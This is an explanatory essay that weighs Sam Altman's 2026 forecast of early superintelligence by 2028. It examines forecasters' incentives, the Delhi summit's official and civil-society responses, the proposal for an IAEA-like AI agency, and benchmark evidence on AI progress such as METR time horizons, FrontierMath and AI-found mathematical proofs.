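Suppose a listener gives early superintelligence by February 2028 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a disinterested expert would predict it 60% of the time if it were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't, the expert's prediction would multiply the odds by six and raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 40%. If a chief executive who needs money would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, his prediction would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%.

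If Altman would make the same forecast whatever the facts, a listener who started at 10% should stay there. The numbers are invented, but no motive of this kind lowers the estimate below its starting point. That would require Altman to be more likely to predict superintelligence when it wasn't coming than when it was. A critic who moves from "he would say that" to "so it won't happen" commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from.

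Altman may just as well have sought the money because he believed the forecast, though people who make this argument also tend to assume that he made the forecast because he needed the money. Someone who sincerely expected superintelligence soon, and thought it would take enormous amounts of compute, would try to raise enormous amounts of money. According to Analytics India Magazine, Altman said that when OpenAI started he hadn't realised how much it would need for compute. The magazine also describes the argument on social media over his willingness to burn so much money on AGI. OpenAI's negotiations with Amazon in February 2026 aren't evidence either way, because Altman would have had reason to pursue them whether he believed the forecast or was only using it to raise money.

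Cases in which Altman's stated beliefs and OpenAI's need for money would lead to different decisions are more useful evidence. In September 2026 Altman supported slower AI development and ruled out a share listing that year, according to IBTimes India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supports slower AI progress, rules out 2026 IPO* (2026), and neither is an obvious way to raise money. In another small example, he told CNBC that OpenAI was leaving AGI clauses out of new deals because it thought AGI was too near for them to make sense. A company that believed its own timeline might negotiate this way. But this is his own explanation, and Amazon may have refused to sign anything that could end early.

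### The critics' interests

The same skepticism applies to people who reject the forecast. LeCun is the founder and executive chairman of AMI Labs, whose business depends on LLMs falling short of human-level intelligence. The company would lose much of its reason to exist if LLM companies produced an early superintelligence in 2028. Like Altman, LeCun has investors to convince, and his claim that LLMs are a dead end is as useful to AMI Labs as Altman's forecast is to OpenAI.

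LeCun held his view while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist and Meta was investing heavily in LLMs, so he can't have adopted it to promote the company he founded later. It is harder to find a period when Altman's optimism worked against his commercial interests, because he has been raising money for OpenAI for as long as he has been making forecasts about it. This makes LeCun's sincerity easier to establish than Altman's, but it doesn't strengthen his argument. LeCun may have founded his company because he had believed the argument for years, and Altman may have raised the money because he believed the forecast.

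Marcus has less money at stake, but more of his reputation. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise that more data and chips would be enough to produce AGI, a premise he had "long argued was unlikely to succeed". Fortune introduced him as a best-selling author known for challenging contemporary AI and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought. It would embarrass someone with that reputation to announce that the LLM companies had been right. Similarly, Zitron's audience presumably doesn't follow him to be told that OpenAI is a sound investment.

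Comparing the laboratories gives some support to the financial argument. Altman and Amodei gave short timelines, and their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, depended on outside investors. Hassabis gave a longer one, and Google funds his laboratory, DeepMind, from its advertising profits. This pattern is what one would expect if the need for money shortened timelines, but it also fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation, because people with the shortest timelines may be the most likely to leave large companies and start their own. LeCun is an exception, with a start-up to finance and a long timeline, although his investors are funding a different approach. Google also has a motive to favour longer timelines, because a company with a profitable search engine has less to gain from persuading people that everything is about to change. Three or four executives are far too few to separate the explanations.

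### What a disinterested outsider might have said

Someone who held no shares in any AI company, had no rival theory to defend, and knew only what was public on 19 February 2026 would probably have agreed with Altman that the progress in mathematics was real, but would have wanted similar evidence about running a company. They might well have accepted the superintelligence claim as worded, but added that a later date was at least as likely. They would have been unlikely to make the data-centre claim without first choosing a unit of measurement.

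The outsider would therefore have differed from Altman mainly in emphasis, giving a probability and a range of dates instead of only the early date. They would have been free from bias but would also have known less than he did about OpenAI's unreleased models. Forecasters without a stake in the companies have published dated predictions, and comparing those with what happened is a better way to judge Altman's timeline than guessing at his motives.

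## Official and civil society responses

Altman had asked governments to take seriously the chance that superintelligence was a couple of years away, but in Delhi they mostly talked about other things. The summit's final declaration and the main speeches by Narendra Modi, the French president Emmanuel Macron, the United Nations secretary-general António Guterres and the head of the United States delegation seem not to mention superintelligence or give a date for reaching any level of AI. Neither the declaration nor the speeches supported Altman's idea of an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

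This silence is weaker evidence than it appears, because Modi, Macron and Guterres spoke at the opening ceremony, almost certainly before Altman, and officials were circulating a draft of the declaration nine days before he spoke. But Amodei and Hassabis had already given short timelines at Davos in January, so leaders could have addressed the possibility if they had wanted to.

### What the leaders talked about

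In his opening address, published by PMINDIA as *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Modi called AI the kind of turning point that comes every few centuries and said its speed and scale were unprecedented. But he thought that what people chose to do with AI now mattered more than what it might do in the future, and he said that "India does not see fear in AI." He wanted global standards for labelling and watermarking AI-generated content.

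Modi came closest to Altman's subject at the leaders' meeting that afternoon. According to PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, he cited the paperclip problem, a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the world's resources to do it. Such a machine would have to outwit everyone who tried to stop it, so the thought experiment is about superintelligence. He concluded that AI needs human values and guidance, but did not discuss when such a machine might exist.

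India's public computing plans were also modest for a country expecting the data-centre claim to come true. Modi said the national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs and would add 24,000 within six months. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, all 62,000 would draw about 93 megawatts, slightly less than the initial capacity OpenAI had just agreed to take from TCS. But private companies were building far more, and the national programme exists mainly to give start-ups cheap access to chips.

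Macron described "a huge acceleration" in AI over the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), but his main concern was who would control it. He said no country should have to serve only as a market for foreign models, and he promoted France's $109 billion of planned AI investment. He also wanted to keep children under 15 off social networks. If Altman was right about 2028, the countries with the most data centres would have a huge advantage. Macron was less worried about this, saying that "the smartest AI is not the most expensive".

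*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* records that Guterres wanted to "replace hype and fear with shared evidence". He announced that the UN had appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts and said governments would begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. He also asked for $3 billion to help developing countries obtain skills, data and computing power. The panel's members come from many regions and disciplines, so it could be well suited to assessing a forecast like Altman's, but Guterres did not give it that task in his speech.

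The American delegation had the best opportunity to respond, since it spoke on 20 February, the day after the keynote. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said its head, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He didn't name Altman, and he presented this as a position the administration had stated many times. Still, the rejection was a central theme of the visit, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed it among the main points of his speech.

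Kratsios argued that rules should be local because different peoples have different needs. He thought policies built around "speculative risks" protect established companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He saw slow adoption as the main obstacle, and in the United States he blamed it on a lack of public trust and unclear regulation. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, so he was not against all common rules, but he wanted industry to lead in writing them.

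Altman, Modi and Kratsios all compared AI with nuclear power but drew different lessons. Altman wanted an international agency for AI. Modi said a powerful technology can destroy or help, depending on who guides it. Kratsios described nuclear power as a source of abundance that the world had left unused for decades, and didn't want AI to be held back by fear in the same way.

Altman and Kratsios both feared tyranny. Altman thought the danger was one company or country controlling AI and saw international coordination as a safeguard, while Kratsios thought international bureaucracy would itself concentrate control. To answer him, Altman would have had to explain what powers the agency would have and who would oversee it, but he did not do so in Delhi.

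### What governments signed

The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers of the declaration: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries included the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The total later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

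The signatories agreed that AI marked "an inflection point" in technology, a much weaker claim than that superintelligence was near. Most of the text concerns access, skills, science, energy and economic growth. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and on security the signatories favoured "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside technical solutions and suitable policies. They did not appoint inspectors, create an agency or limit what companies could build.

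The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, already had the same opening lines. Diplomats could in theory have added a paragraph on superintelligence after the keynote, but dozens of governments would have had to agree to it within a day or two.

Kratsios's speech can be reconciled with the American signature. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. A text that both Washington and Beijing could sign was unlikely to contain much that either disliked, so it is poor evidence of what any one government privately believed about 2028.

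### The proposal for an IAEA for AI

The IAEA is best known for inspecting nuclear sites, but Altman did not mention inspection when he spoke in Delhi. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he asked only for "international coordination of AI" and a rapid response to change.

OpenAI's 2023 proposal was much more specific. Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need such a body for superintelligence. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or compute, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. It could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", and restrict how companies released their models. The Delhi speech included none of these details. Altman may have left them out because he had only 15 minutes,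 or because he no longer wanted a body that strong.

The timetable is a problem for either version. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was founded in July 1957, about three and a half years later. If an AI agency took as long, counting from the keynote, it would open in autumn 2029. By then, according to Altman's forecast, early superintelligence might have existed for more than a year. Governments that believed him would have had to start almost immediately and work much faster than they did on the atomic agency.

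The IAEA's record also gives the idea mixed support. Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?* (2023) points out that Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme for several years, perhaps a decade, before the agency detected it, and that North Korea left when it wanted a bomb. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites cases in Iran, Syria and Russia to argue that anyone proposing an AI version must account for such failures. Nobody knows how many countries would have built weapons without the IAEA, so these cases don't show that it was useless.

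Other critics doubt that the comparison fits AI at all. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* argues that it is much less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear weapons could. An inspector who finds highly enriched uranium where there should be none knows what it means, but it is harder to say what an inspector should look for in a language model, particularly if its developers haven't noticed the dangerous ability.

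Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, supports creating an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison with nuclear technology is better than many people believe. He argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The most advanced chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch maker of chip-making machines, ASML, while nine countries already have nuclear weapons. But he was writing in June 2025, when Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings there, and he concluded that an agency could establish the facts about AI without being able to settle the conflicts that follow from them.

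Counting chips is also easier than finding out how they are used. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in July that companies train their leading models in data centres that outsiders have little view into, so an inspector would struggle to tell whether a laboratory was following the rules. An agency might know that a company had 100,000 chips but not whether it was using them to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous model.

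No government endorsed Altman's proposed international agency in the main official texts from Delhi, though governments would have to create it. China's cooperation would be essential, but one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese attendance was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the agency would regulate, had both previously backed an international watchdog.

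Altman's proposal was better received that summer. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at a G7 summit in France and discussed common standards for advanced models. Altman then published a fuller proposal for an international forum, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. SiliconANGLE describes the forum as a standards-setting body and contrasts it with the stricter rules preferred by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, which are closer to those the US Federal Aviation Administration applies to aircraft safety.

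The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, had criticised Altman on this point in Delhi. According to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), she thought he supported only the most cosmetic regulation and preferred voluntary standards to legal requirements. Her view doesn't fit OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which included compulsory audits and limits on deployment, but it fits the vaguer Delhi version and the July forum much better.

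### Civil society's criticism of the summit

Campaigners had little chance to question Altman in person. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers did not admit civil society groups on the day of Modi's speech. Altman gave his keynote the same day. Hickok and colleagues acknowledge that India opened the wider summit to the public and made room for campaigners' own sessions, but they object that those sessions had little connection with the meetings where governments made decisions.

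Four days before the keynote, Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argued in Tech Policy Press that the summit gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments" (*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, 2026). Chief executives had their own roundtable and a place at the leaders' meeting, while trade unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable. Of the 793 public events Gupta analysed, government bodies helped organise about 40%, and multinationals and industry associations ran another 35%.

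Gupta spoke before Altman made his forecast, but his point affects how people heard it. Even if no government has checked it, a chief executive's prediction sounds more like official advice at an event opened by a prime minister and attended by heads of state than on a podcast, where it is a businessman's opinion.

In *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Amber Sinha (2026), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, described both the Paris and Delhi summits as trade events intended to attract private investment. On that view, governments had little reason to ask Altman hard questions about superintelligence, because they wanted his company to build data centres. Because India's own AI guidelines were so light, Sinha did not expect it to lead on global rules.

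The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*, from January, accuses industry leaders of attending these summits while "studiously" ignoring other international forums on AI. This criticism applies more directly to Altman's proposal, because executives who want a new global agency could start by attending the existing forums. They might reply that a new body is necessary because those forums have no power over advanced models.

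### Present harms and a possible superintelligence

Some critics argue that talk of extreme future dangers draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Security researchers Afina and Lewis made a version of this argument in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), objecting that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. In February 2026, AFP reported Altman's call for an agency alongside the concerns of researchers and campaigners who wanted stronger action on job losses, sexualised deepfakes and online scams.

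Surveillance was another neglected subject. Gupta pointed out that India's policy documents on AI omit its use in policing and welfare, where a mistake can put an innocent person in jail or deny a family its food rations. An agency to inspect future superintelligence would not help these people, who need a right of appeal now.

In Delhi, however, business seems to have pushed these subjects aside, rather than superintelligence. Gupta's search of the programme found words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity" throughout, while "surveillance" and "discrimination" were mostly absent from the titles of the high-level sessions. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* was more favourable, praising the discussions for dealing with effects that people can already observe, such as those on jobs, language, bias and online safety, instead of human annihilation.

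Kratsios also wanted less talk of speculative risks, but he hoped governments would focus on opportunities instead, while many campaigners hoped they would regulate present dangers. A government that dismisses superintelligence as speculation will not necessarily do more about facial recognition.

Altman's request that governments prepare can be reasonable even if his date is unlikely. A town may build flood defences against a river that has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, because a flood would do severe damage and there would be no time to build them once the water was rising. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, provided the preparations cost little compared with the possible harm. Governments also need years to train inspectors and negotiate treaties, so if they waited for certainty, they would probably act too late.

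Many sensible preparations would help even if Altman's forecast is wrong. Independent audits could look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, and officials who understand how models work could deal with scams today and more capable systems later. Job losses are part of the debates about both current harms and superintelligence, since Altman predicted that AI would disrupt current jobs.

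The critics' argument is stronger where the two aims compete. A parliament has time for only a few AI laws, so spending a year designing an agency for superintelligence may leave welfare claimants without protection. Badly designed precautions can also do harm. Marginal Revolution raised the concern that an international agreement would lead to excessive regulation at home, and strict licensing could leave the market to the few companies that can afford it. These are good reasons to choose preparations carefully, but not to ignore the possibility of superintelligence.

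### What governments did later

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. By early December six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The accord has little in common with an international body like the IAEA, because it is national and voluntary.

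The name is misleading because an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term can therefore cover an ordinary chatbot or a program that sorts tax forms, neither of which would meet Altman's description. If an agency announces in 2028 that it is using Super Intelligence, the announcement will not be evidence that his superintelligence claim has come true.

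Guterres also became more urgent. On 23 November he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That deadline falls in late November 2027, about three months before Altman's "couple of years" ends. There is no good evidence that the Delhi forecast prompted either his call or the American accord.

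## Scored predictions and measured AI abilities

How quickly governments should act depends partly on whether the forecast is on track. Altman proposed no way to check this, but his examples of superintelligence suggest one. By early December 2026, there were good measurements of AI's abilities in mathematics and software, and rougher ones of its ability to do commercial work.

### What would settle the forecast

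A fair test of the research half of Altman's definition is whether an AI system can pick a worthwhile problem, solve it without human guidance, and produce work that specialists rank above that of the best people in the field, ideally in several sciences. The test of the business half is whether companies run by an AI do better over several years than similar companies under good human managers. If no system came near either standard by the end of 2028, the superintelligence claim would have failed on any ordinary reading. If one met the research standard only in mathematics, people would disagree about whether the claim had come true.

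Even a clear outcome would not show how good the forecast had been. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score:

score = (p − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gave early superintelligence a 30% chance would score 0.49 if it arrived and 0.09 if it didn't. Altman gave no probability, so nobody can work out his score.

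Other predictions are easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected at least one company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had created AGI. Anyone can see whether a company has made such a claim, although the company might be wrong.

The data-centre claim is harder to test because intellectual capacity has no agreed unit. An example with invented numbers for 2028 shows how much the choice of unit matters. In it, a billion people each do 2,000 hours of intellectual work a year, and data centres run 300 million copies of an AI model nonstop, or 8,760 hours a year each. The copies spend half their hours on tasks they do as well as people, and waste the other half on tasks they can't do. People spend 40% of their working hours on the kinds of task that AI can do.

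| What one counts | People | Machines | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours of work | 2.0 trillion | 2.6 trillion | Machines |
| Hours weighted by quality | 2.0 trillion | 1.3 trillion | People |
| Only hours on tasks AI can do | 0.8 trillion | 1.3 trillion | Machines |

Other reasonable assumptions also change the answer. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the software tasks they complete. If each useful machine hour were worth three human hours, the machines would be ahead even when only their useful hours are counted, with the equivalent of 3.9 trillion human hours. But if every waking hour of eight billion people counted as thinking, the human total would be about 47 trillion hours, and the machines would be far behind. Altman and a critic could therefore agree on every fact about 2028 and still disagree about whether the claim had come true.

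### Altman's earlier forecasts

Altman had made several dated predictions before he came to Delhi, and OpenAI had set itself two targets for automating its own research.

| When | Forecast or target | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2032 | Not yet due |
| January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Half right |
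| September 2025 | Discoveries people could not make alone, in "another couple of years" | About September 2027 | Arguably met early, in mathematics |
| Reported February 2026 | OpenAI has an intern-level AI research assistant | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Reported February 2026 | OpenAI has a fully autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

Only one of Altman's own predictions, the one about agents, had clearly come due. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), he said that in 2025 the first agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". The scorecard gave him four out of ten. Agents existed and some firms used them, but it cited figures from the research company Gartner that 74% of companies still struggled to get AI beyond small trials. The score is one website's opinion, but it seems about right, since Altman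 correctly predicted that agents would arrive but expected them to affect most businesses too soon.

OpenAI's target of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 is harder to score, because interns vary widely and the target came with no test. By then, the best models could do programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day, which is beyond many interns, but they were much less reliable at deciding what was worth doing. A generous judge would say that OpenAI had met the target, though a stricter one would first want to see the assistant work in an ordinary research team for a month.

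Altman had already given Die Welt almost the same date in September 2025 as he gave in Delhi. Both dates were considerably earlier than his 2024 timeline. February 2028 is only about 1,250 days after September 2024, whereas two thousand days runs to March 2030 and three thousand to December 2032. His wording was stronger in Delhi, where he spoke of "early versions of true superintelligence" rather than discoveries that would start to feel like superintelligence.

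Altman's forecast slipped by five months between the Die Welt interview and the keynote, but the larger change since 2024 was toward an earlier date. The slip could be the start of a pattern in which the forecast always stays two years away, though two statements are too few to establish that.

### How well other people predicted AI progress

Altman's record is too short to show how far to trust him, but many other people have published numerical forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions about the previous 18 months with what happened. He included forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public, himself and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Some of the forecasts came from surveys and others from LEAP, a forecasting panel that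 Todd joined in August 2025.

Almost all forecasters underestimated AI's progress in 2026. Most forecasters thought AI would complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

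Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that allowing six to 18 months for what the leaders predicted within six would have been fairly accurate. Multiplying Altman's two years by the same factor of one to three gives a date between early 2028 and early 2032. This rough guide suggests that Altman's date is more likely to be too early than absurd, but Todd based it on short-range predictions, and errors may grow differently over longer periods.

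Todd wasn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His results support the view that sceptics were wrong to call that hype. But he also recorded his own errors, including a median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. That matters for Altman's wider predictions about jobs, because the economy has so far stayed fairly normal despite very capable AI systems.

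The forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate than Todd's account might suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median respondent to a survey had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents' predictions were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Most of the large misses Todd describes came from 2026, when AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone had expected.

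Some people who were not raising money for an AI company also made forecasts around the time of the summit. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. She put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. By March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative.

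In November METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The figure came from a new set of tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but Cotra's January forecast now looks rather good and her worry in March slightly premature. She was predicting performance on software tasks, which is much narrower than superintelligence, but she gave a number and a range that readers can check, and Altman did not.

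### What the time horizons show

METR explains how it measures time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and an average of their successful times becomes the length of the task. METR then runs the model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the length. Such a curve can take this form:

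P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A 27-hour horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model may finish that task in far less than 27 hours.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's figure of 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They had to use harder tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the models. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

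If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 485 hours by February 2028, or roughly 12 weeks of full-time work. By the end of 2028 it would exceed 3,000 hours, well over a year's work. If progress slowed to the 2019 to 2025 average of a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach only about three weeks by February 2028. Both results loosely fit "our current trajectory", since AI keeps improving, but neither establishes Altman's date. No particular horizon marks superintelligence, and completing half of all three-month programming tasks is different from outperforming the best scientists.

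The statistician William Fithian also criticised the measurements in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while tasks longer than that got steadily harder. Raising the length of task AI could do from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier progress was less impressive than it looked, but models can now do tasks well over half an hour long.

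In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what happens if METR's figures for how long tasks take people are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the test, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A 27-hour horizon could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so a 2028 date depends much more on what happens to the pace over the next year.

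A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The contractors who provide the human completion times know no more about the project than a new employee would. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. His figures imply that at 80% reliability, AI could handle real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

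Naam's most striking comparison, which puts the extrapolated horizon at 133 times OpenAI's real one, is probably unfair to METR. It relies on an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September, while METR later reported 27 hours at only 50%, a much easier standard. When Naam matched the same models more carefully, the gap at OpenAI was 33 times, which is still very large. Employees may give AI vague or impossible tasks, but customers and boards of directors do too, and a system that runs a company will have to cope with such tasks.

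There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, which would support a forecast of faster progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached them, and its researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

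### Altman's research test

Broad measures of AI ability rose quickly in 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. The index is good for comparing models, but no score on it corresponds to the best human scientist.

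FrontierMath has almost stopped being useful for measuring progress because models solve nearly all of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of its hardest level, Tier 4, according to the Chinese technology publication QbitAI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched that level in July 2025. Every FrontierMath problem already has a known answer, so solving them all would show great skill but produce no new mathematics.

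AI systems produced new mathematics in the autumn. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checkable version. Early in November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider reported that the company's AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal Claude model had found the argument.

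The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the number of primes follows a known estimate. The mathematician Levent Alpöge published it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independent checking programs had accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 parts of the library compiled without error and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

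Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median estimate of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Expert forecasts can therefore be decades too cautious, so a survey of researchers may not refute a short timeline even when it appears to.

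In mathematics, AI nearly meets Altman's standard of "better research than our best scientists". The best mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades without solving them. The main reservation is that people still guided some of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to measure how much each contributed. The Aaronson-Ambainis and invariant subspace proofs are stronger evidence of what AI can find by itself, although people presumably chose the problems.

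Mathematics is also unusually favourable for AI because a computer can check the answers. The same is true of much programming, so both fields are well suited to training by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in those two fields and may not extend to work that is harder to check. LeCun had allowed for some success in mathematics, so the proofs do not refute his view.

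In other sciences, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These results are impressive, but a company launching a product naturally picks its best examples, and they don't show how often the models fail at similar problems. In biology or chemistry, a system must also wait for experiments, which no amount of computing power can speed up much.

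Models were weakest at deciding which research is worth doing. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The designs were improving, though, and METR rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Altman was promising AI that could come up with good research questions as well as answer them.

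### Altman's business test

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the nearest thing to a measurement of commercial ability. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

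That is more than a sixteenfold improvement in 13 months, which makes it hard to maintain that AI is only good at exams. But the best agent still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects. A freelancer with that failure rate would soon run out of work, though an AI that costs very little and delivers in an hour might still find customers.

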